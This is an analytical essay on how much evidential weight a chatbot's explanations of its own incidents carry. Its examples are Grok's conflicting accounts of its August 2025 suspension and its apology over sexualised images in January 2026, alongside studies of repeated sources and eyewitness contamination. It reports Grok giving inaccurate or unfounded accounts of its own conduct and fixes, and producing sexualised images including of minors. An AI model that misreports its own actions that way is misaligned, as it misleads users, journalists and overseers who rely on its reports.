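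This is a good objection to the third step, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. If the newcomer is unsure whether the forecaster is any good, her followers' trust is evidence that she is. Her followers are more likely to agree with her when she is right, so the second ratio is above 1. The effect is limited, because once the newcomer knows that the forecaster is good, another satisfied follower adds very little evidence.

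In a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, Alexandra (2014) finds the argument persuasive for climate science. Many climate scientists accept some of their colleagues' results without repeating the work, but they know whose results to accept. Their agreement is therefore some evidence even when it rests on only a few studies.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As Barnett presents it, people can rely on a source autonomously or non-autonomously. A person who relies on it autonomously considers whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the claim with what they already believe. Lackey argues that this person's agreement adds support even if their belief rests entirely on the source, while the agreement of someone who merely parrots the source adds none. She attributes this to the irrationality of parroting,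 so she sees no need for a principle about dependence.

Barnett replies with an example about telling the sex of chickens. Millions of people use the same method, which is right 90% of the time, and Barnett stipulates that nobody can misapply it. They are all rational and competent, and none of them parrots anyone. Still, a listener who hears one of them call a chicken male should be 90% confident, and should be no more confident after hearing the rest. Anyone who knew about the method could have predicted that they would all agree. For Barnett, this predictability makes an extra opinion worthless, whether or not anyone copied it.

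The chicken example is relevant to Grok because nobody in it copies anyone. On 11 August, users could see Grok's posts about Gaza and conclude that a suspension so soon afterwards must be connected. If Grok produced the same explanation from the same posts, without any user's theory in its input, that would add almost no evidence to theirs. Whether users or Grok named Gaza first therefore matters less than it might seem. Even if Grok's guess was worked out from public facts rather than copied, it isn't independent of other people's guesses from the same facts. Wright, a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, likewise argues that deciding for oneself is not equivalent to probabilistic independence, but values autonomy among experts because it brings in more varied criticism.

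Barnett accepts that Lackey is right about many cases of checking, and explains them by the same test. Suppose Chad looks over Beth's working before copying her answer. If he never changes anything, his agreement is predictable and adds no evidence, however careful he seems. If he catches half of her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer, his agreement does add evidence, because he is twice as likely to agree when she is right as when she is wrong. If Beth is right five times out of six, as Barnett assumes, Chad's agreement raises confidence in the shared answer from 83% to 91%, compared with 96% for an independent student.

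Suppose Chad checks only whether Beth is generally reliable and, if she is, copies her exam answer. His agreement is informative to someone who did not know the result of that check. Someone who already knew that he trusted her learns nothing more from his agreement, and would have the same reason to trust her answer if Chad had missed the exam.

### When rumours get more reliable as they spread

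According to Alexandra, Coady extends the idea of a filter to rumours. People don't want to look gullible, so they tend to pass on only the rumours they find plausible. Many people have therefore judged a widely spread rumour plausible, and Coady concludes that the further a rumour spreads, the more reason there usually is to believe it. He makes an exception for rumours that spread because they satisfy some psychological or social need.

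Alexandra objects that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe. Antisemitic communities in medieval Europe found the blood libel (the myth that Jews murdered Christian children for their blood) plausible, but its popularity was no reason to believe it. Coady's claim holds in some settings. Alexandra mentions research on workplaces, where rumours tend to be accurate and become more so over time. People at work often have something to lose by believing a false rumour, some of them have relevant information, and they know which colleagues are reliable.

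The theories about Grok's suspension spread in nearly the opposite conditions. Most of the people posting were strangers to one another and lost nothing by being wrong. Musk was almost the only participant who knew X's reason, and he didn't give it in any detail. The Gaza explanation also suited people who already suspected X of suppressing criticism of Israel, so it could have spread widely whether or not it was true. These are reasons to give the speculation a low likelihood ratio, and even the 2 in the calculation may be too high.

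### Whether a chatbot filters well enough

A chatbot's repetition of an explanation adds evidence if the chatbot is more likely to repeat the explanation when it is true than when it is false. Suppose Grok would repeat the Gaza claim 60% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false. Its reply would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and would raise the claim's probability from 33% to 43%. If Grok would repeat the claim 90% of the time in either case, its reply would add no evidence.

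Chad can catch Beth's mistakes because he has the logic problem in front of him. Grok had nothing comparable in August, since the answer was in X's records. It could still have looked for useful evidence, such as a post about Gaza from shortly before the suspension or a statement from X. It could also have rejected theories that conflicted with known facts.

The conflicting replies show little sign of such checks. Whatever filter Grok applied must have let several false explanations through.

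A language model may well drop an absurd theory, because its training favours text that sounds plausible. But the people posting on X had already judged whether the Gaza theory sounded plausible, so the model's filtering adds evidence only if it responds to something they missed.

Grok could also act as a meta-expert, in Coady's sense, by selecting well-informed sources. It did something like this in July 2025, when it adopted xAI's account of its antisemitic posts. But users could read that account for themselves, so Grok's answer gave them little further reason to believe it. On 11 August, there was no well-informed account to select.

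Tests in which chatbots repeated planted or false claims suggest how often a chatbot repeats a false explanation. The likelihood ratio, which measures how well the chatbot filters explanations, also depends on how often it repeats true ones in the same conditions. A chatbot that accepted 40% of false explanations and 80% of true ones would make many mistakes, but its agreement would still have a likelihood ratio of 2. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Grok partly agreed with human fact-checkers, which suggests that it can tell some true claims from false ones. But fact-checkers mostly deal with claims on which somebody has published evidence, and in this case nobody had.

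A proper test would use incidents whose causes were later established, such as outages or mistaken suspensions that a company eventually explained from its records. Researchers would collect the theories, both true and false, that circulated before the company's explanation and give them to a chatbot that had not been trained on that explanation. They would ask it for the cause many times, in neutral words, and compare how often it repeated the true theories and the false ones.

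The test would also need to compare the chatbot with a simple rule, such as choosing the theory that appears in the most posts. If the chatbot did no better than the rule, its reply would add nothing for someone who had already counted the posts. Nobody seems to have run such a test on chatbots' explanations of incidents they were involved in.

### Whether people discount copied sources

An account that only repeats another would do little harm if readers ignored it. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people ignore such repetition. They ran five online experiments, each with 240 adults in three groups of 80.

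In the first experiment, people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. One group read four articles that said it would and one that said it would not, each citing a different expert. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four positive ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

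Compared with people who read only one positive article, those who read four articles with four experts were 15 points more confident, and those who read four articles with the same expert were 13 points more confident. The 2-point difference was not statistically significant, so three repetitions of one expert had nearly the same effect as three more experts. Failure to notice the names doesn't explain this result, because participants were good at picking out the cited experts from a list afterwards, and the result was the same among those who made no errors.

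Yousif and colleagues then tried to rule out reasons that might justify this. Readers might assume that journalists check their experts, so the second experiment used student essays about a tax policy in Sweden. The essays in favour all contained the same six facts, so reading more of them gave no new information. In the third experiment, people had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In the fourth, the researchers first asked people whether they would find several articles more believable if they had different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, 16% chose the same source and 33% thought it made no difference. Those who chose different sources still didn't rate the two cases significantly differently.

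| Experiment | Increase in confidence with different sources | Increase with one repeated source |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | 15 points | 13 points |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax | 12 points | 11 points |
| News articles, sources identified first | 14 points | 11 points |
| News articles, only people who had said different sources are more believable | 20 points | 14 points |
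| News articles on a bear at a school | 23 points | 4 points |

People may discount a repeated source a little, though far less than Goldman's argument would require. In the first four experiments, different sources always scored slightly higher, by 1 to 6 points. The largest of these gaps comes from a comparison of only about 80 people, too few to detect a modest difference reliably. In the third experiment, the gap became statistically significant after Yousif and colleagues removed the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in each group.

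The fifth experiment had a very different result. The articles were about whether a bear had appeared at a local high school, and their sources were students there. Four articles citing four students raised confidence by 23 points, but four articles citing the same student raised it by only 4. People evidently can see that a single sighting remains a single sighting however many articles mention it. (They may not have discounted the repetition fully, since the 4 points became statistically significant when the researchers removed the extreme ratings.)

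Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for matters that nobody can observe directly. The participants may also have been more reasonable than they seem. Economists often work from the same data, so four economists may not be four independent sources, and participants who assumed this would see less difference between the groups. Participants may also have thought that the writers all chose the same expert because that expert was the best. The researchers admit that even the student essays don't rule this out, since the students might have picked the most persuasive source. Coady's argument about meta-experts would then justify some of the extra confidence.

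Later work suggests that people do better when they can easily see that the sources are independent. Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes a 2022 study in which Saoirse Connor Desai and colleagues reduced the illusion by telling people how the original sources had used evidence to reach their conclusions. Participants found independent agreement more persuasive only when the researchers strongly emphasised that the sources were independent.

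Alister and colleagues (2025) used invented social media posts, which are closer to what people saw on X. The posts claimed, for example, that narcissists are more politically engaged, and cited either several experts or the same one repeatedly. On average, people were slightly more confident in the claims when the posts cited different experts. But a minority of participants produced this effect, with only 23% consistently preferring the independent sources.

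The cause of a suspension is in some ways more like the bear than like Japan's economy, because someone at X could look it up and everyone else relies on what others tell them. People discounted repeated reports of the bear, but those articles named the same student each time, so readers could see that they all depended on one sighting. Grok's replies about Gaza were in the first person and did not name any posts as the source of the explanation, so even a reader who would discount a repeated source could easily mistake Grok for an independent one.

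## How news reports turn a chatbot's answer into an apparent source

Half of Grok's replies on X get 20 views or fewer, so most people who saw its explanations of the suspension probably saw them in the news. Reporters write "Grok said" where they would usually write "a spokesperson said". Readers seldom learn what question Grok was answering or what text it had in its context. Once a report is online, later searches about the suspension can return it.

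### From a post to an article and back

In the full loop, people on X would guess at the cause of the suspension, and Grok would repeat one of their guesses in a reply. A news site would quote the reply as Grok's own account. A search tool could then return the article, and Grok would draw on it when somebody else asked about the suspension.

The evidence for this in August 2025 is uneven. The claim that users' guesses got into the early replies is an inference, because none of those replies came with a search trace. News sites did quote the replies. Grok's web search could almost certainly reach the resulting articles, since Grok often cites established news outlets, but no published trace from that week shows it opening one.

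The best evidence that a later reply drew on the coverage is a reply quoted in The Hill, in which Grok described what "Grok itself claimed in now-deleted posts". Deleted posts don't normally turn up in a search of X, so the model's context probably included text by somebody who had noticed the deletions. NBC News had reported them on Monday evening. eKantipur describes a similar reply, in which Grok said the suspension lasted 15 to 20 minutes. A model can't time its own suspension, but The Deep Dive gave the same estimate. The replies probably drew on the coverage, but this isn't proven, because users' posts could have supplied both details.

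The Hill then quoted three sentences of the reply near the top of its story and called the reply "the statement". If the reply did draw on press coverage, The Hill's readers were reading a summary of what other people had written about Grok, attributed to Grok itself.

Circular reporting occurs when a claim seems to be confirmed by a second source that actually took it from the first. The best-known cases involve Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student added to its article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers picked up the invented name, and the article later cited one of them for it. In 2009 an anonymous editor added a false first name, Wilhelm, to the article on the German politician Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, and other editors defended it by pointing to news reports that had copied it from Wikipedia.

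Wikipedia keeps every earlier version of a page with the time of each change, so people could work out that the edits came before the newspaper reports. Nobody can check the order of events this way for Grok's deleted replies unless someone saved them with their timestamps.

### The headlines of August 2025

Reporters had much the same material on 11 and 12 August but framed it very differently. Some headlines gave the Gaza explanation as the reason for the suspension, some attributed that explanation to Grok, and others focused on the contradictions. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* put Musk's denial in the headline.

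| Outlet or reporter | Headline, in part | How it treats the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The New Arab | "Grok suspended on X over posts accusing Israel of Gaza genocide" | Gaza, as fact |
| Arab News | "xAI temporarily suspends Grok after Gaza genocide remarks" | Gaza, implied by "after" |
| Daily Sabah | "Grok shut down briefly after Gaza genocide post" | Gaza, implied by "after" |
| The Daily Beast | "X Suspends Elon's Chatbot After Grok Spews Hate Speech Again" | Hate speech, implied by "after" |
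| Mediaite | "Grok Says It Was Suspended For Accusing Israel and US of Genocide" | Gaza, attributed to Grok |
| Herbert | "Grok claims it was suspended from X for accusing Israel" | Gaza, attributed to Grok |
| Rizwan | "Did Israel-Gaza Comments Spark It?" | Gaza, as a question |
| Dawn | "Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims" | Confusion, with Gaza in the background |
| Al-Sibai | "Grok Offers Bizarre Explanations for Why It Was Deactivated" | Conflicting explanations |
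| PC Gamer | "Grok doesn't actually know why it was suspended" | Musk's denial |

"After" is convenient for headline writers because it literally gives only the order of events, while most readers will infer a cause. The Arab News article qualifies its headline with "reportedly" in the first sentence, and includes the "platform glitch" explanation and Musk's denial. Someone who sees only the headline in search results misses these details, as does a chatbot working from a short extract.

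The Daily Beast mistakenly presented Grok's explanation of its suspension as one of the events leading up to the suspension. It wrote that X banned the chatbot "after Grok itself admitted" to hate speech, but the only admission in the article is the "inappropriate posts" reply, which Grok posted after the account was restored.

A report's choice of verbs can also make a chatbot seem authoritative. NDTV wrote that social media accounts "claimed" Grok was suspended and that Grok "clarified" that the claim was false. These verbs lend authority to Grok's answer, even though the users were right. Al Bawaba's *Elon Musk Grok chatbot faces brief suspension drama on X* (2025) describes the same denial as Grok having "initially dismissed" the reports, which leaves open who was right.

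Reporters who noticed the contradictions weren't always careful about other claims. PC Gamer sensibly described Grok as "parroting" the kind of reason people give for a suspension, but it also called the suspension "obviously just an accident", though its only source for that was Musk. VICE listed several of the conflicting explanations but still treated the replies as a sign of Grok's attitude, writing that if Grok ever turned out to be sentient, this would be an example of an AI "openly rebelling against its creator".

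### Who wrote "inappropriate posts"

Gizmodo wrote that the trouble had forced X "to briefly suspend the chatbot for what it vaguely described as 'inappropriate posts.'" The only quoted statement in the article that contains the phrase is Grok's reply, but most readers will take "it" to mean X. Gizmodo notes at the end that X had not immediately responded to a request for comment, and the notice on the suspended account mentioned only a breach of X's rules. "It" could also refer to the chatbot, in which case the sentence is accurate but easy to misread.

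In July, Value the Markets had already used the phrase, taken from xAI's statement, in the headline *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*. Grok probably reused that wording in August. If so, its answer made xAI's description of one incident look like X's description of another.

The misreading doesn't seem to have spread far. Al-Sibai, who credits Gizmodo, attributes the phrase to Grok.

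### How many reporters were behind the articles

Anyone who searched for the cause in the following days would have found many articles mentioning Gaza, but they came from fewer newsrooms than it seemed. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* is a reprint of an AFP article. PC Gamer, The Daily Beast and eKantipur all credit Business Insider for some of their information.

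Other articles share wording without attribution. NBC News began *xAI's Grok offers political explanations for why it was pulled offline* by reporting that X "appeared to temporarily suspend its AI chatbot, Grok, on Monday", then mentioned Grok's several explanations. Daily Sabah has the same opening but continues with "after users found it was talking about Israel's actions in Gaza". This adds a cause to a cautious sentence, and Daily Sabah gives no source for it. Arab News and NBC News share two successive sentences almost word for word, one on the removal of the posts and one on Israel's denial of genocide.

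AFP's report also shares phrases with NBC's, including one about antisemitic comments inserted "into answers without prompting". Only NBC News and AFP report that Grok blamed users who flagged incorrect answers, and neither quotes the reply. AFP may have taken this claim from NBC, so this entry in the list of Grok's explanations could rest on one reporter's paraphrase.

News reports can also attribute one speaker's details to another. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua called the suspension "obviously just an accident", as PC Gamer had, and then wrote that Musk had admitted a "stupid mistake" of automatic moderation. In his recorded remarks, Musk mentioned a "dumb error" but not automatic moderation. Grok had mentioned it in the reply about an "automated flag" that Daily Sabah quoted. ITC.ua may have picked the detail up from Grok's replies or simply assumed it. In either case, a reader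 of the article would think that Musk had confirmed one of the chatbot's explanations.

Reference works can make such claims last longer. Wikipedia and the databases that record AI incidents rely heavily on news reports, so an editor who counted articles would find plenty of apparent support for the Gaza explanation. Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, also cites Grok's own posts. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) describes how a language model drafts and maintains its entries. *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026) reports that its review of suggested corrections froze around 24 April 2026. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and Grokipedia had resolved none of them in the three months before August. During that time, a reader who spotted a chatbot's guess in an entry had no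 working way to get it changed.

### The apology of January 2026

The August reports were about a suspension that lasted minutes. The following winter, news outlets treated Grok's replies as a company's response to a far more serious failure.

In late December 2025, Grok got a new image-editing button, and users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Grok posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. Some of the images showed children.

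The apology was for an image of two young girls. A user asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened", and Grok replied that it deeply regretted generating the image on 28 December, that this was "a failure in safeguards", and that xAI was reviewing the matter. On the night of Thursday 1 January, after another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that some people had got upset over an image and that "It's just pixels", and signed the message "Unapologetically, Grok". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reports that several users also had Grok rewrite the apology in the voice of the comic Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

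The phrase "lapses in safeguards" comes from a different exchange, which much of the later argument about the apology overlooked. According to Ars Technica, a user complained of alerting xAI to the problem for days without getting an answer. Grok replied, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Nobody had asked for an apology there, but the complaint already contained the accusation. In another reply, from the Thursday, Grok wrote that there had been "isolated cases" involving minors. That reply began, "I've reviewed recent interactions", according to the Daily Beast's *Elon Musk's X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Grok can search public posts, so it may have looked at a few, but a reader would imagine something closer to an internal inquiry.

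Reuters based its first report on these replies from Grok. *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of 'minors in minimal clothing'* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quotes Grok throughout and mentions that xAI answered an email from Reuters with "Legacy Media Lies". An Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) describes that message as automated. The Canadian broadcaster CTV, which published the Reuters story, asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the post and received the same three-word reply.

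Other newsrooms gave the replies more authority:

- CNBC wrote that Grok "blamed" lapses in safeguards and had said it was "urgently fixing" them.
- Newsweek's headline had Grok apologising. So did NewsNation's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, although its text mentions that a user had asked for the apology.
- DW, the German broadcaster, began its report with Grok "searching for solutions".
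- Tech Digest, a Nigerian site, wrote that xAI itself "has acknowledged lapses in safeguards".

CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* called the reply an "admission" and wrote that Grok had "independently taken some responsibility". CBS News also interviewed Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an American organisation against sexual violence, who criticised xAI for "saying that these cases" were isolated. His objection to the word "isolated" was fair, but the word came from Grok's reply, so he was criticising xAI for a position that no one at the company had publicly taken.

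### What X and xAI said later

X first responded publicly on 3 January, when its safety account posted that the platform removes illegal content, permanently suspends the accounts involved and works with the authorities. According to *Musk denies awareness of Grok sexual underage images*, the post did not address the apparent gaps in Grok's safeguards. In mid-January Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. According to TechRadar, he also said that Grok makes images only when users request them, but conceded that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected.

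In the meantime, X had limited image creation by the @grok account to paying users on 8 January, and the following week it announced that the account would no longer put real people in revealing clothing for any user. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* adds that X promised to stop Grok from generating such images wherever they are illegal. NPR's Huo reported that Musk challenged users to get past the new moderation and that several quickly did. Conger and colleagues found that the @grok account no longer responded to most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, and that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's app or website.

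Only some of Grok's claims matched this record. The image of the two girls existed, and *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* (Molloy, 2026) describes the request that produced it. The ages in the apology were Grok's own estimate. Grok could have taken these facts from the thread, without access to xAI.

"Isolated cases" was badly wrong. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images from 29 December to 8 January. That suggests a total of more than 23,000 among all the images from that period. With so few cases in the sample, chance could move the estimate by about a fifth in either direction, and people may disagree about which images count as sexualised, but no reasonable correction would reduce the total to a handful. A smaller figure was available at the time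 from the non-profit group AI Forensics, which examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found 30 that showed young or very young women or girls in bikinis or transparent clothes.

The claim about urgent fixes is harder to judge. X's later restrictions suggest that the old safeguards were inadequate, and engineers may have been working on the problem on 2 January, but there was little outward sign of it. The following Tuesday, Wired reporters watched Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or partly undressed in under five minutes. The first known restriction came two days later. Neither X nor Musk ever adopted the chatbot's explanation, and Musk held users mainly responsible.

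The partial match between Grok's reply and the later restrictions is weak evidence that the reply was based on real information. Companies nearly always announce a fix eventually after a product causes a scandal, so a model imitating company statements will often be right about a fix.

### The criticism of the coverage

Three writers objected within days. Orland, in Ars Technica, compared the two requests and argued that nobody would trust a human source who gave both answers within 24 hours. He also argued that a model's reply can depend too much on the wording of the request to count as an official statement. He complained that some reports had repeated Grok's assurance of a fix when neither X nor xAI had confirmed one.

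Techdirt went further and argued that language models never admit anything because they can only generate text, and that the press had treated this text as a corporate confession. It noted that Reuters later changed its headline and added more reporting, while most of the other misleading headlines stayed up.

Molloy was mainly concerned about who escapes responsibility. "Grok says" gives readers the impression that somebody at xAI has found the problem and is dealing with it, when the company had only issued a dismissal. She suggested focusing the story on that dismissal, with a headline such as "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).

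The better objections to relying on Grok's claims about fixes are that Grok had no known source for them and that xAI had never approved them. Molloy and Techdirt rest much of their case on Grok's lack of awareness, which is a weaker argument. Investigators rightly rely on flight recorders, which have no awareness, because they record what the aircraft did. Even a fully conscious Grok would have had nothing to report about fixes without access to xAI's engineering plans.

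Orland's argument about leading requests also has a limit, because users could not get just any answer they wanted. Ars Technica reports that dril, a well-known humorist on X, asked Grok to take back the apology and call its critics paedophiles. Grok refused and wrote, "my apology stands". But the refusal doesn't show that the apology expressed a settled position. The apology was probably in the thread, which makes a model more likely to write something consistent with it, and developers train chatbots to avoid such insults.

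Molloy's point about responsibility is the strongest because it doesn't depend on any theory of what language models are. Readers of those headlines could reasonably have believed that xAI had accepted fault and promised repairs, when it had publicly done neither.

### Old explanations and second chatbots

News reports can also reuse a chatbot's quoted self-explanation months later as background. In May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, Nolan and Smith's article in Fortune printed a long explanation by Grok that included a promise to "focus on relevant, verified information". Three months later, NBC News quoted the same promise in its report on the suspension. It also repeated Grok's claim, taken from The Guardian, that its creators had instructed it to raise the subject. AFP's report of the same week included xAI's explanation, an "unauthorized modification"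 of the prompt, but NBC's left it out, so a reader who learned about the May incident from NBC would have had only the chatbot's version.

In that case Grok was probably right that an instruction existed, so the damage was small. But NBC's article would have looked the same if Grok had invented the instruction. Later reports that repeat a quotation tend to leave out the doubts raised about it at the time.

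The other variant involves a second chatbot. After the antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025, Grok stopped answering on X for more than 12 hours, by some users' count. LatestLY's *Grok Explains Why It Stopped Replying to Users on July 8* (2025) includes the headline of another story from the same Indian site, "Perplexity Reveals Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Became Silent". Perplexity had no known access to xAI's systems, but because it comes from a different company, its answer looks like that of an outside witness. xAI did not publish its technical account until four days after the posts. Before then, a search could have found the company's short statement of 8 July, news reports and users' guesses, the same texts that Grok would have found. If both chatbots had given the same reason, their agreement would have shown mainly that they had drawn on the same pages.

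LatestLY also made the opposite mistake when it credited Grok with an explanation about deprecated code. xAI had written that technical explanation itself and posted it through the @grok account. Readers can therefore see "Grok explains" applied to both an informed statement from the company and a guess by the chatbot.

### The case for quoting Grok

Reporters have a reasonable defence. Grok is a public product with millions of users, so it is news when its posts contain accusations of genocide against governments or several explanations for its own suspension. The companies also made it hard to get better information. In August X did not immediately answer The Hill, NBC News, AFP or Gizmodo, and in January xAI's press address returned an insult. Because xAI also uses the @grok account for real announcements, a reporter on deadline cannot always tell who wrote a post. CTV asked and got no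 useful answer.

Some of the August reports also handled the replies well. NBC News attributed each explanation to the bot and wrote that X "appeared" to have suspended the account. Mediaite mentioned that Grok was answering a user's question. Many of the replies disappeared within hours and can be studied only because journalists copied them.

AFP's reporter went further and questioned Grok directly. Grok's answers, including "Musk and xAI are censoring me", existed only because the reporter had asked for them. The article's opening sentence described Grok as lashing out at its owner, which is a fair description of the tone. But the article gave the accusation several lines without indicating what evidence Grok could have had for it.

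The defence applies to a report that quotes the chatbot, gives the request that produced the answer and says that the company didn't comment. Tech Digest's statement that xAI "has acknowledged" the lapses falls outside it, because the same article quotes xAI's response, "Legacy Media Lies".

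## What would let a chatbot's account count as independent evidence

Police try to take statements from witnesses to a robbery early, before the witnesses have discussed it with each other or followed the case in the news. They keep witnesses apart where they can and ask what each one has read or heard about the crime. Statements taken this way can still be wrong, but if two agree, copying is a less likely explanation.

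Research on human witnesses suggests that similar precautions for a chatbot, such as turning off its search tool before asking about an incident, would achieve much less than they do with people.

### What publicity does to human witnesses

In October 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam. No television film of the crash exists. But when Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen (1996) asked people about it for *Crashing memories and the problem of 'source monitoring'*, more than 60% said they had seen the crash on television, although they had only heard about it from others. *Crashing Memory 2.0* (Patihis and Loftus, 2016) gives the figures as 55% in one study and 66% in the other, and adds that about 45% of participants described what the nonexistent film showed.

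The question itself had suggested that a film existed, and later research found that this kind of suggestion considerably affects people's answers. Patihis and Loftus describe a Dutch experiment about the murder of the politician Pim Fortuyn, which nobody had filmed either. When researchers asked people whether there was a film, 27% reported having seen it and 6% gave false details. When they asked "Did you see the amateur film", the figures rose to 63% and 33%.

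Many of these people may not have had a false memory. *What's behind crashing memories?* describes a study in which Smeets, Telgen and colleagues asked 88 people about the Fortuyn footage and then interviewed them thoroughly. Two-thirds had reported seeing the footage, but fewer than 10% gave details that they could not have seen. Once the researchers explained that no footage existed, most participants said they had not fully understood the question. Some may have reasoned that such a famous event must have been on television and that they must have watched it.

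Patihis and Loftus found a similar gap in an experiment with 297 students, about ten years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They gave 202 of the students a questionnaire about non-existent footage of the plane that crashed in Pennsylvania, and 33% reported seeing it and gave at least one false detail. The other 95 answered questions about an unrelated news story. About 40 minutes later, interviewers asked everyone about the footage. Only 13% described a detailed false memory, but those who had answered the misleading questionnaire were more likely to describe one. An investigator's own questions can therefore contaminate a later statement, even if the witness has avoided the news.

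Talking to another witness can also change an eyewitness's account. In *Memory conformity*, Gabbert, Memon and Allan (2003) showed the two members of each pair different videos of the same crime, so each saw some things the other did not. Some pairs then discussed the crime, while the researchers kept others from doing so. Everyone then took a memory test alone. Of those who had discussed the crime, 71% reported things they had only heard from their partner. People aged 60 to 80 were no more prone to this than people aged 18 to 30.

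The borrowed details were in the partner's video, so a witness who adopted them might have given a fuller and more accurate account of the crime, but that account could no longer confirm the partner's. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Eyewitnesses Talk, Justice Is Distorted* explains that how much people borrow depends partly on how confident and expert the other witness seems and how awkward it would be to disagree.

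News coverage can even affect what people report about their own bodies. In 2007 the manufacturer of Eltroxin, a thyroid drug, introduced a new tablet in New Zealand with the same active ingredient but different inactive ones. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports of problems with the drug since 1973, according to Medsafe's *The Eltroxin formulation change*, an analysis by the centre's head. By the end of August 2008 the centre had received 663 reports about the new tablet, 622 of them after newspapers and television took up patients' complaints in mid-June.

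In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports from the month before each of three television stories with reports from the month after.

| Story | Median reports a day, before | Median reports a day, after | Symptoms that the story mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 13.5 | Rose more than other symptoms |
| Second | 6 | 18.5 | The only ones to rise significantly |
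| Third | 12 | 15.5 (not a significant rise) | One of two rose significantly |

The reported symptoms match those on television, which is good evidence that the coverage influenced what people reported. It doesn't prove that they imagined their symptoms. Some may have felt ill for months and only learned from the news what might be causing it, or that they could report it.

The monitoring centre considered this problem at the time and looked for stock phrases that patients might have picked up from the media. It found few and concluded that there was a real issue with the tablets. It also had 30 reports of symptoms that went away when patients stopped taking the tablets and came back when they started again. These reports are not conclusive, because the patients knew what they were taking and expectation can also produce symptoms. The number and wording of the reports could not show whether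 the new tablets were equivalent to the old ones, but tests of the tablets found that they were, and that they contained as much of the active ingredient.

### What is left when search is off

Each person in Gabbert's experiment had watched a video, so keeping partners apart preserved a memory that discussion would have altered. Crombag's participants had never seen a film of the crash. Without any news of the crash, they would not have reported seeing a film, but they would have had nothing else to report.

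Grok was in much the same position on 11 August 2025, because it had no memory of the suspension that other people's posts could distort. With search off, it would still have had to answer, probably without X's reason in its context or training. A denial is one of the likelier results, because the account was working when the user asked and the model might have had no evidence that it had ever stopped. Grok might instead have given a stock excuse, such as a glitch, or repeated the user's own theory. Some of its replies that day did deny the suspension, although nobody outside xAI knows whether it had searched before writing them.

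xAI's July instruction to Grok 4 not to search when asked about itself has the same weakness. As Willison quotes it, the instruction tells the model to "represent the identity you already know", which is reasonable advice about a surname but no help with an event that the model knows nothing about.

A model may also answer without indicating that it lacks the information. Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several language models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording the question 32 slightly different ways for each person. The best model, GPT-4 as of July 2023, gave the right date 54.4% of the time. When all 32 of its answers for a person agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. A tester who turns off search and gets the same explanation every time therefore can't conclude that it is true.

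These models are old, and the prompts asked for a date without suggesting that the model could decline to give one. By August 2025, Grok could at least write that official details were unclear, but it also gave confident answers on the same day with no better information.

Turning off search is still useful when the relevant facts are already in the context, as the altered instruction probably was in May 2025. Tracing where an explanation came from can also help, but tracing the Gaza explanation to users' posts would not have revealed X's actual reason.

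### Schneider's test for consciousness

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner faced the problem of copied testimony years earlier, when they proposed a test for whether an AI system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it feels like to be that system. In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, they suggested asking the system about ideas that people grasp easily from their own experience, such as life after death or two minds swapping bodies. A system that had read what people write about these subjects could answer well without having any experience, so they also proposed cutting it off from the internet and keeping it from learning about consciousness and neuroscience before the test.

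Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, point out that this would be hard to arrange. The system needs enough information to understand a question about surviving the deletion of its program, but not enough to work out what a conscious being would say. They also argue that the test would convince few of the people it is meant for, because anyone who worries that a machine could imitate consciousness without having it should also worry that such a machine could pass the test.

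Today's chatbots learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including the material that Schneider wanted to withhold. In *If a Chatbot Tells You It Is Conscious, Should You Believe It?* (Scientific American, 2025), she writes that chatbots' claims to be conscious "say nothing, one way or the other". She recommends testing systems during development, before they train on information about consciousness.

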